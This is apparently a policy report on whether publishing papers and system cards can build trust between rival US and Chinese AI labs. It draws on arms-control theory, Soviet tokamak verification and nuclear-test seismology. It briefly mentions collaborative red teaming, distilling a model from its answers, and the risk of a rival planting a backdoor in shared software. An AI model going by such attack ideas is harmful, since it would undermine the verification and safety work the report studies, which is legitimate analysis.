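# Scientific publication as a confidence-building channel between US and Chinese AI labs

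## What rival AI labs need to know about each other, and what a paper can tell them

The United States and China dominate AI development, and their companies compete. Each side still has reason to care how carefully the other works, because a badly tested model that helped someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon could do harm far from the country that built it. Rival governments had comparable worries in the Cold War and responded in part with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing data or inviting visitors, meant to reduce a rival's fear or misreading without a binding treaty. Scientific publication might serve the same purpose between AI developers. They already publish papers, safety reports and test results, mostly for customers, regulators and other researchers. It is less clear whether a competitor in the other country has good reason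 to believe any of it.

Policy depends partly on what each country expects the other to do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might continue if the United States stopped. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues saw the same fear in both countries, where lawmakers appeared to be backing away from stricter rules to avoid falling behind.

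### The developers and their claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the US contest to build one is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also make models. The Chinese field is far more crowded, and Gul puts the number of competitive firms there in the dozens. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own model families, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026.

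The two industries also differ in how much access they give outsiders. The leading American labs mostly keep their models proprietary, so customers can send questions to a model but never hold a copy. Chinese developers are strong in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. An American lab can therefore examine many Chinese models on its own machines, but a Chinese lab cannot do the same with the best American ones. However, an American observer has many more companies to track, and Gul notes that Chinese releases tend to arrive without warning.

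A rival would first want to check how capable a model is. Developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. These scores are fairly easy to inflate. For example, a model can score well because its training data contained the test questions and it has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination.

Rival labs also need to know whether the developer ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A rival can download an open-weight model and run such a test itself, but that does not show whether the developer ran one before release, or what it did about the result.

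Developers make claims about safeguards mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually issued at release. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A safeguard's value depends on who has the model's weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further and remove some of the safeguards trained into it.

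A lab's unreleased work is the hardest for its rivals to check. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access and started a programme to help defenders patch the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Outsiders knew about the model because Anthropic chose to tell them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments routinely exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on internal capabilities, partly so that each could judge whether the other was getting close to something catastrophic.

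### Openness, confidence-building and verification

People often confuse openness with confidence-building, though a lab can do either without the other. Openness means making information or a working model publicly available, for whatever reason. A company may release open weights simply to win users. Confidence-building means taking a step intended to calm a rival. A private telephone line between two governments can serve that purpose without making anything public.

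Verification means checking a rival's claim in a way that would probably expose it if it were false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines it more narrowly, with treaties in mind, as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification does not require openness, because an inspector who has signed a secrecy agreement can check a great deal without publishing anything.

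Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that a developer has described its declared work accurately, meaning that the models came from the stated training and the evaluation results are correct. The second is to establish that there is no undeclared work, whether through unexplained use of known data centres or in unknown ones. Papers can help with the first task at most, because a lab could publish only true statements about its released model and still have another model it hasn't disclosed.

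For the undeclared part, Baker and colleagues look to other evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. The hardware methods could probably be circumvented until much more research is done, and in 2025 nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of them. The alternatives to publication are therefore stronger in theory but, for now, mostly unavailable.

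### When a statement persuades

A statement is persuasive only to the extent that an honest party is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, Yoder (2026) expresses this condition in terms of cost. A signal is credible only if it would be costly for a dishonest sender, even if it costs an honest sender nothing.

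In an illustrative example, a rival starts out 50% sure that a certain lab tests its models for dangerous abilities. Labs that test publish a safety report 80% of the time, while labs that don't test publish one 60% of the time because a report is good publicity and takes little effort to write. Among 100 labs of each kind, 140 would publish a report, and 80 of those, or about 57%, would be labs that test. Seeing a report from the lab should therefore raise the rival's confidence by only about seven percentage points.

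Suppose there is also an independent check, which testing labs pass 90% of the time and other labs pass 10% of the time. Then 72 of the 80 testing labs that published would pass, along with 6 of the 60 other labs that published. Of the 78 labs with both a report and a pass, 72, or about 92%, would be testing labs.

The same sum in odds is shorter:

1:1 × (80/60) × (90/10) = 12:1

At each step, only the ratio between the two rates matters. If a law obliged every lab to publish a report, the ratio for having one would be 1, and the report's existence would carry no information, though its contents still might. The check can lose its value too. If a lab can choose what the checker sees, and labs that do not test learn to pass 60% of the time, the rival ends up at 67% instead of 92%. The multiplication also assumes that the report and the check are independent evidence. If the same people prepared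 both from the same records, the rival would be counting the same evidence twice.

Silence is informative too. With these numbers, a lab that publishes nothing drops from 50% to 33%, a bigger change than the rise the report produced. Economists build on this in an argument called unravelling, in which the best producers disclose, buyers start to treat silence as a bad sign, the next best disclose to escape suspicion, and so on until only the worst stay quiet. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers cope with not knowing what an AI system can do, finds that real markets follow this pattern less neatly. It notes that good producers of consumer goods disclose while bad ones often do not, and warns that AI suppliers can show off favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations. A weak lab can therefore publish only its favourable results instead of disclosing everything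 or staying silent.

Some forms of publication make that harder. In peer review, independent specialists question a paper under an editor's oversight before a journal publishes it. DeepSeek put its R1 model through this process at *Nature*. Reviewers can demand a missing detail or an extra test, so they are more likely to expose careless work than a post on the lab's own website would be. But they still rely largely on what the lab gives them. A joint evaluation, a test that two or more parties design, run or check together, takes away some of the developer's control over the evidence.

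Promises can also carry weight if breaking them hurts. A 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds and applies them to AI:

- A lab can tie its own hands, for instance by committing in public to test its models, so that backing out costs it reputation.
- It can sink costs at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
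- It can accept instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- It can take on reducible costs, which it pays up front but may earn back, such as work on models whose reasoning people can inspect more easily.

A system card alone is weak on nearly all of these counts. Writing one costs little compared with training a model, and a rival may never learn that a statement in it was wrong.

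Honest labs can also struggle to reassure each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder accepts that reassurance is possible but thinks the literature has made it look too easy. The available gestures often leave even well-meaning senders more exposed, so they hold back and look the same as hostile ones. A rising power may also behave well only because it is still weak, and the receiver may not be able to tell what a friendly act was about.

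Yoder writes about states, but the points apply to companies with little adjustment. A lab that publishes freely while it is behind may stop once it is ahead. An American reader of a Chinese open-weight release has to guess whether the lab wanted to be transparent or to gain market share, and it could easily be both.

### What a convincing check gives away

Better access would strengthen weak signals, but it would also expose other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off and identifies it as the main obstacle in the history of arms agreements.

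Their model has two countries, one that might arm in secret and one that might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that secret arming is not worth trying. It must also not give the monitoring side so much useful information that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum for how open the monitored side must be, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal works.

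Surprisingly, if the ceiling is removed so that inspections reveal only compliance, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored side can open up until any cheating would be caught. Agreement fails in the model because inspections leak other secrets, not because of distrust alone.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the 2003 war followed. An AI company's refusal to show something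 is likewise not necessarily an admission of guilt.

American and Soviet negotiators did better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. The CIA had written in 1951 that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but carry more risk of "sensitive disclosures" by the United States. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the other missiles made there. The Soviet side could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided the remaining risk was tolerable.

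AI has no such sensor yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how another instrument used under the same treaty told missile types apart by their neutron signatures. It notes that such nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can validate. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. Research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

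AI also looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. The trade-off gets worse when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make, or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when it is kept near other secrets. A trained model is a set of files, and the same model may write office software and find security holes. An inspector who could examine it fully would almost be able to copy it. Even an inspector who could only question it at length could save the answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. The trade-off eases when both sides trust a neutral third party, when they have better ways to watch from outside, or when their societies are already fairly open.

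Cooperation on safety research raises the same worry in a milder form. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general or help the weaker side catch up. It might also expose national secrets, as tests for biological or nuclear knowledge easily could, or let one party plant a backdoor in shared software. The paper places research on verification methods and shared protocols among the safer areas. It cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

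Safety information can also reveal something about a lab's capabilities, even when it contains no technical detail. In Ding's model, a lab finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to warn the public. The warning proves only that the danger exists. But advanced projects run into dangers more often, so a rival who hears the warning may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. Labs that are ahead lose the most when rivals speed up, so they keep quiet more often.

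In an illustrative example using Ding's equations, six in ten labs that find a danger are far ahead, and a rival speeds up if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab issuing a warning is one of them. An advanced lab loses 2 units when the rival speeds up, and any other lab loses 1. If warning is worth 2 units to a lab, before subtracting the expense of preparing the report, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced labs warn only two-thirds as often as the others. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, both kinds of lab warn 50% more often, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. In both cases, the rival puts the chance that a lab issuing a warning is far ahead at exactly 50%. Someone who looked only at the number and quality of published warnings would see the improvement but not that the rival was speeding up more often.

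This is theory, and Ding says that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But in the same model, if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings do reduce that risk, even after counting the rival's acceleration. Adding a confidential channel to the public one can sharply reduce the rival's efforts to catch up after each public warning.

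### The measures proposed in 2023

The list of possible measures that most directly addresses AI models of this kind dates from 2023, when OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on the subject. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published its proceedings that August. The participants' proposals, with a difficulty that the proceedings raise about each, were these:

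| Measure | What it was for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Asking a rival who or what caused an escalation | The other side may not answer, as China's military did not during the February 2023 balloon crisis |
| Incident sharing | Pooling reports of failures, near misses and unexpected model behaviour | No agreed meaning of "incident", and unclear reasons to report accurately |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Describing uses, limits and test results without giving access to the model | Outsiders struggle to verify the contents |
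| Content provenance and watermarks | Showing where an image or text came from | Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and image compression can remove some others |
| Collaborative red teaming (trying together to make a model misbehave) | Finding dangerous abilities and preparing for them | US arms-export rules restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearsing a crisis | Hard to organise where trust is low |
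| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common tests, and common examples of what a model should refuse | Refusals cover only dangers that people already know about |

The participants thought competitors might hold table-top exercises within a track-two dialogue, which consists of unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, some of whom advise their governments. (Official US–China talks on AI came later, in 2024.) The participants also suggested that states could publish their procedures for testing and approving AI systems. The least revealing version would be to name the people responsible for approving a worrying capability.

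The entry on system cards bears most directly on publication. Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that the cards often described the base model, before the last rounds of safety training, while the public could use only the finished product, so nobody outside could repeat the tests. The problem is worse between adversaries, since a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. The proceedings recommended backing the cards with joint red teaming for this reason.

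Two things limit what the workshop can establish. None of the institutions named on the paper is Chinese, though some participants stayed anonymous, so the list largely reflects one side's idea of what would reassure both. The proceedings also rely on the view that safety and performance are separate lines of research, which would let labs share their safety work and keep their performance work private. Bucknall and colleagues cite training on human feedback as a prominent exception, since it began as a safety technique and also made models better products.

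### Four questions for each case

The historical and present-day cases that follow differ a great deal in subject and period. The same questions apply to all of them.

1. Who makes the claim? A company, a ministry and a single scientist stand to gain different things from shading the truth, and lose different things if someone catches them.
2. Who can check it? For an open-weight model the answer may be anyone with enough computing power. For a company's internal test records it may be only the company's own staff, or an inspector whom the company lets in.
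3. What would the check miss? Rerunning a benchmark on a released model is a good test of the published score and no test at all of the model still in training.
4. What does the check give away? The cost may fall on the lab under examination, as when a rival learns how far ahead it is, or on the examiner, whose questions about biological weapons show what the examiner already knows.

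## Soviet fusion research, 1956 to 1969: results believed after a British team measured them

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in a hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s, physicists in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were each secretly trying to control it in a reactor. They had to heat a gas to millions of degrees, turning it into plasma (a mixture of free electrons and ions), and use magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the reactor walls.

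Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, trace the first Soviet fusion reactor designs to the wish for bomb material. Andrei Sakharov calculated that his reactor could produce up to 100 grams of tritium, a hydrogen-bomb ingredient, every day. Secrecy was so tight that for a time the code words "goo" and "altitude" replaced "plasma" and "temperature" even in top-secret reports.

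### Kurchatov's lecture and the 1958 declassification

On 26 April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, described some of this research to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. He had come to Britain with the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. TIME's report on the lecture, *Soviet-Controlled Fusion*, noted that the British and American programmes were still secret.

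ITER's *60 years ago*, a history by the international project building a large fusion machine in France, describes what Kurchatov disclosed. He showed equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs of "pinches", devices in which an electric current squeezes the plasma that carries it. He reported that some pinches gave off neutrons and admitted that a number of facts remained unexplained. Little of this was new to the Harwell physicists, who learned mainly that Soviet scientists had been following much the same path. That made them good judges of the lecture, because they could compare it with their own unpublished results.

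Governments were less enthusiastic. Some Western officials, especially in the United States, suspected a trick to lure naive physicists into giving away secrets. In the House of Commons, one MP asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information. Two weeks later, according to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister R. A. Butler said the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification.

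Full declassification took more than two years. Meanwhile, physicists presented related work at open conferences without mentioning fusion reactors, and Shafranov and colleagues recall that those in the secret programmes could recognise one another from what they said in their talks. On 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the American and British delegations announced that they had completely declassified their fusion programmes, though most of the information was already public. The Soviet side released four volumes of its own papers for the conference. Kurchatov's lecture probably helped bring about declassification, but officials also had to be persuaded that fusion was still basic science and posed no military threat.

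### ZETA

In January 1958, between the lecture and the Geneva conference, Harwell announced a breakthrough of its own. Its scientists said that ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch, had heated plasma to 300 electronvolts, or about 3.5 million degrees. ZETA also gave off neutrons, which a plasma produces when it is hot enough for fusion. Thonemann, Butt and colleagues (1958) published the work in *Nature* as *Controlled release of thermonuclear energy*.

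The interpretation was wrong. Instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons, and Harwell had to withdraw the claim in May. Soviet physicists had come close to the same mistake in private. In July 1952 their counters detected neutrons from a pinch, and Lev Artsimovich, who led the research, calmed the excitement by demanding very thorough checks. He later told American colleagues that those neutrons had not come from a hot plasma either, and that he had insisted his group abandon pinches.

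ZETA's error went uncaught when the results were published in *Nature*, a leading journal, but the paper did show Shafranov and a colleague what Harwell had built. They had tried to work out the machine's design from newspaper reports, which made it look spherical, and had guessed wrong. The paper described the machine reliably but not its performance, and a rival reading it in Moscow could check neither directly.

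### The T-3 claim

The Soviet group had meanwhile turned to the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that combines a strong magnetic field around the ring with an electric current through the plasma. The current heats the plasma and also twists the field lines, which helps hold the plasma in place. Princeton's main machine, Model C, was a stellarator, which twists the field with external coils instead. The stellarator so impressed Kurchatov at Geneva that he pressed his designers to switch to it. The T-3 tokamak survived partly because Shafranov and a colleague argued for it.

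For years, plasma leaked out of ring-shaped machines about as fast as the physicist David Bohm's formula predicted. Many physicists feared that this was a law of nature. At a conference in 1965, Artsimovich reported confinement almost ten times longer than the formula allowed. Lyman Spitzer, the stellarator's inventor, replied that the result did not yet prove that the Bohm losses were absent.

Artsimovich made a stronger claim in August 1968 at a conference near Novosibirsk. He said electrons in T-3 and a smaller tokamak had exceeded 10 million degrees and the plasma had stayed hot for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. Princeton's stellarator had never passed one million degrees or held its plasma for more than a thousandth of a second. The French physicist Jean Jacquinot, quoted in ITER's *August 1968*, remembers the talk as "a thunderclap". He may remember it as more dramatic than it seemed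 at the time, since Kadomtsev (1969), a Soviet fusion theorist, wrote that the conference had produced "no sensational reports".

The Soviet group had worked out an average electron temperature from indirect measurements and had not measured it directly at any point in the plasma. Sceptics objected that a small number of "runaway" electrons might have distorted the result. An electric field can accelerate such electrons so much that collisions barely slow them, and they carry a great deal of energy even when most of the plasma is much cooler. Jacquinot recalls Mel Gottlieb, the director of Princeton's laboratory, telling Artsimovich that this must have happened. Gottlieb proposed putting a wire into the plasma to stop the runaways and watching the temperature drop.

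A wrong temperature would also have undermined the claim about confinement. Physicists estimate how well a machine holds heat by dividing the energy in the plasma by the power needed to keep it hot. If the electrons were half as hot as reported, they would hold half as much energy, so the estimated confinement time would be halved. Bohm's formula also predicts twice the confinement time for a plasma half as hot. The reported advantage over the formula, a factor of 30 at Novosibirsk, would then shrink to about 7.5.

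Physicists also disputed the ions' temperature. The Soviet group first measured the energies of neutral atoms escaping from the plasma and got 4.5 million degrees, according to Tuck and Lubkin's *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, a pair of *Physics Today* interviews from June 1969. Some physicists thought this method gave too high a temperature, so the group also counted neutrons from fusion reactions, which gave 5 million. The agreement was useful evidence, but the same people had made both measurements on their own machine, and physicists had reason to be careful with neutrons after ZETA.

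### The British measurement

Artsimovich then made an unusual offer to Sebastian Pease, who had co-written the ZETA paper and now directed Culham, the laboratory that had become the centre of British fusion research. He invited Pease to send a team to measure the plasma temperature in T-3 with lasers, using a method Culham had spent five years developing.

ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* tells the story largely through Mike Forrest, who went to Moscow with Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson, Peter Wilcock and the technician Harry Jones. They took about five tonnes of equipment and needed top-level clearance. The Soviet physicist Chuyanov went to Culham in return.

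T-3 stood in the Kurchatov Institute, where the Soviet nuclear weapons programme had begun. To make the measurement, the team had to open the machine's chamber, fit windows for the laser, and keep the laser steady in a basement that vibrated badly. The work took months, and the hosts grew impatient.

The technique, Thomson scattering, works because free electrons deflect a tiny part of any light that passes through them. A laser supplies light of a single wavelength. Since the electrons are moving, each one shifts the wavelength of the light it scatters, much as a passing siren changes pitch. Some electrons move towards the detector and others away from it, so the scattered light spreads over a band of wavelengths, and the hotter the electrons are, the wider the band. For light scattered at right angles, its intensity I at a wavelength shift Δλ is approximately

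ln I = constant − (mc² / 4kT) × (Δλ / λ)²

Here λ is the laser's wavelength, kT is the electron temperature in units of energy, and mc² is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass, 511 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Lazarus (1983), in *A comment on the calculation of Te from Thomson scattering data*, describes the usual procedure. Physicists plot the logarithm of the intensity against the square of the shift and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the temperature. (Lazarus also warns that fitting the line this way introduces an error of its own.)

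A hot plasma spreads the scattered light over a much wider range of wavelengths than a cool one. With red laser light of 694 nanometres, the intensity falls to 37% of its peak at a shift of about 19 nanometres if the electrons are at 100 electronvolts, and at about 61 nanometres if they are at 1,000 electronvolts. Researchers can also work out how many electrons there are from the total amount of scattered light.

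This answered Gottlieb's objection. Runaway electrons can hold much of a plasma's energy, but they are very few in number, so they contribute little to the scattered light. Most of the light comes from ordinary electrons in the small region where the detector is pointing.

By early August 1969 the team had fired its laser into 88 of T-3's plasma discharges. Most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. Peacock and his colleagues published the results in *Nature* that November. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* reported electron temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. The results agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

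The laser did not measure the temperature of the ions, which must be hot for fusion to occur, or show directly how long the plasma held its heat. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), a compilation of results from many machines, lists T-3 in 1969 with electrons at 1.05 keV but ions at only 0.3 keV, and a confinement time of 3 milliseconds. That is well below the 10 to 20 milliseconds announced at Novosibirsk, but the two figures may be for different quantities, because a discharge can stay hot for longer than it holds any given portion of its heat.

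### How American laboratories responded

Robinson presented the measurements in 1969 at a meeting in Dubna, near Moscow. Meade, in a later talk at Princeton's plasma laboratory, said that sceptics became advocates "overnight" and that the phone lines from Dubna to Princeton were busy with instructions for modifying Model C. Princeton converted Model C, a stellarator, into a tokamak in six months, and it soon reproduced the T-3 results. This was in one respect a stronger check than the British measurements, because Princeton's physicists had built the machine themselves and could test it however they liked.

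But American interest had begun before Dubna. Artsimovich spent a month in the United States in the spring of 1969, lecturing and visiting laboratories. Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) reported in July that his visit had prompted a wave of proposals for similar machines, from Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT and others. The British team was still taking measurements then.

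Artsimovich's reputation probably helped. He had criticised other groups' fusion claims, and Tuck and Lubkin portray him as a physicist who said what he thought. When Lubkin asked about future priorities, he said he would advise the American government to wait a year or two, until his group was sure it had interpreted T-3 correctly, which suggests he was not trying to sell the tokamak. The talks and papers had already persuaded some Americans that tokamaks were worth trying before the laser results gave the sceptics a reason to agree. Those results also made it easier to justify rebuilding a major machine. The US Atomic Energy Commission went on to fund several tokamaks.

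### How far the case applies to AI

The Soviet reports made the claim specific enough to test by naming a machine, a temperature and a duration, but they could not settle the matter alone because every number came from the group making the claim. The Culham team then brought an instrument that Culham had developed and understood, and could have refuted the claim by measuring only one million degrees. The invitation was some evidence, in the sense Yoder describes, because it carried little risk for an honest group and would have exposed a dishonest one.

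The measurement was also easier to believe because it came from a third country. Princeton had the most to lose if tokamaks were better than stellarators, but its scientists accepted a British measurement of a Soviet machine. Britain was an American ally, and Culham's main stake was in showing that its laser technique worked. Chinese and American labs would need to find an examiner they both trusted as much.

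Conditions were also unusually favourable. Despite its origins, fusion had little immediate military use by 1969 because nobody could build a working reactor. The visit still revealed some details, as Forrest noticed that most of the equipment around T-3 looked crude but a few pieces were sophisticated enough to seem military. The Soviet authorities could tolerate that, but a lab that opened up a frontier model to outsiders would reveal much more.

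Temperature also has an agreed physical definition. Gottlieb and Artsimovich disagreed about the temperature in T-3, but both knew what would count as an answer. Joint testing of AI models can settle a question almost as well as the Culham visit did when the question is whether a model can complete a particular task, but much less well when it is whether the model is safe.

Artsimovich's group also wanted others to see its success and gained standing when the British confirmed it. The drawback was that Princeton matched T-3 within months. Artsimovich seems to have accepted this easily, since he had called for "active cooperation" between countries and different lines of research. An AI company would probably regret allowing an inspection if a rival caught up that quickly afterward.

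Finally, the visitors examined one machine, which their hosts wanted them to see. Their laser had to be inside the building, whereas instruments can detect weapons tests from abroad. The British could not have learned anything from its readings about work elsewhere in the institute, just as testing a released model reveals nothing about a lab's unreleased ones.

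## Nuclear test seismology, 1958 to 1990: from shared science to treaty verification

The Culham physicists had to enter a Soviet laboratory to check the T-3 claim. An underground nuclear test is easier to check from outside, because instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the seismic waves it produces. Scientists in both blocs studied those waves for three decades and often published their findings openly. Even so, the US government spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty limit, partly because of a measurement error that an American review panel had recognised in 1977.

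### Agreement in 1958, breakdown in 1959

In 1958 the US and Soviet governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to detect violations. Khrushchev at first rejected this as a delaying tactic and said technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted the condition in May, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998).

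The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville calls the conference in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. Scientists from the two blocs had begun meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences a year earlier, but these experts represented governments. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said they would need no political guidance, yet his government had sent one opponent of a test ban, one moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman.

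Underground explosions gave the experts the most trouble. They had data from only one, an American test called Rainier, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (a yield of 1.7 kilotons). They still agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that the system would have about 180 control posts around the world, and that each year there would be between 20 and 100 earthquakes on the continents that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton test. Inspectors would visit the sites of these earthquakes.

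The agreement broke down over new data. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic waves, and American seismologists concluded that small tests were considerably harder to detect than the conference had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new results. When the experts met again in November 1959, they argued about the quality of the American seismograph and about whether a large cavity could muffle an explosion. According to the American theory, a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, while one Soviet scientist suggested that it might even strengthen the signal.

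They also argued about which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two stations in California and every reading taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The American mathematician John Tukey accused him of distorting the numbers. From the same explosions, the two delegations derived different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of a test with a yield of Y kilotons:

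American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and differ most for small tests, the ones that mattered for a ban. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so by the American figure, a monitoring system would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviet delegation first put the number at 7,400 and then at 3,000.

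Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Hans Bethe supported a ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both defended the muffling theory. The transcripts contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. There was so little data that both readings were defensible, and every scientist knew which one suited his government. Two AI labs arguing over a few shared test results could easily end up in the same situation.

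A year later, Latter was in another dispute, over the Soviet delegation's report that a 660-ton chemical explosion had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton nuclear test would have under Rainier's conditions. He refused to accept the report because the Russians had "not given any confirmatory details". Few details of the explosion emerged until the 1990s. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the report understandable now that seismologists know how much the two countries' test sites differ. In 1963 the governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground testing.

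### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) is the fullest account of the dispute that followed. Both men were involved in the dispute. Gregory van der Vink had directed a congressional study of the subject, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for a test ban.

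Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The delay made verification harder because each side was supposed to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area only on ratification. Without those figures, the Americans could not calibrate their estimates against a Soviet explosion of known size, and some senators cited the uncertain estimates as a reason not to ratify.

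Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They begin with P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air and usually arrive first. Each station measures the height A of the wave and the duration T of one cycle, and calculates a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here C corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. After averaging over many stations, seismologists convert the magnitude into a yield with a second formula:

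m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how fast magnitude rises with yield. Seismologists have to estimate both from explosions of known yield, and the Americans had derived their values mainly from tests in Nevada.

Nevada test data are a poor guide to the yields of explosions at the main Soviet test site, which lay near the city of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Nevada site is in a geologically active region, where unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it transmits them strongly. An explosion there therefore has a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, a difference seismologists call magnitude bias. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan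 island and the formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Published constants show how large the error could be. Khalturin and his co-authors quote one set for Nevada, from Murphy (1981), and one for Semipalatinsk, from Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992):

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

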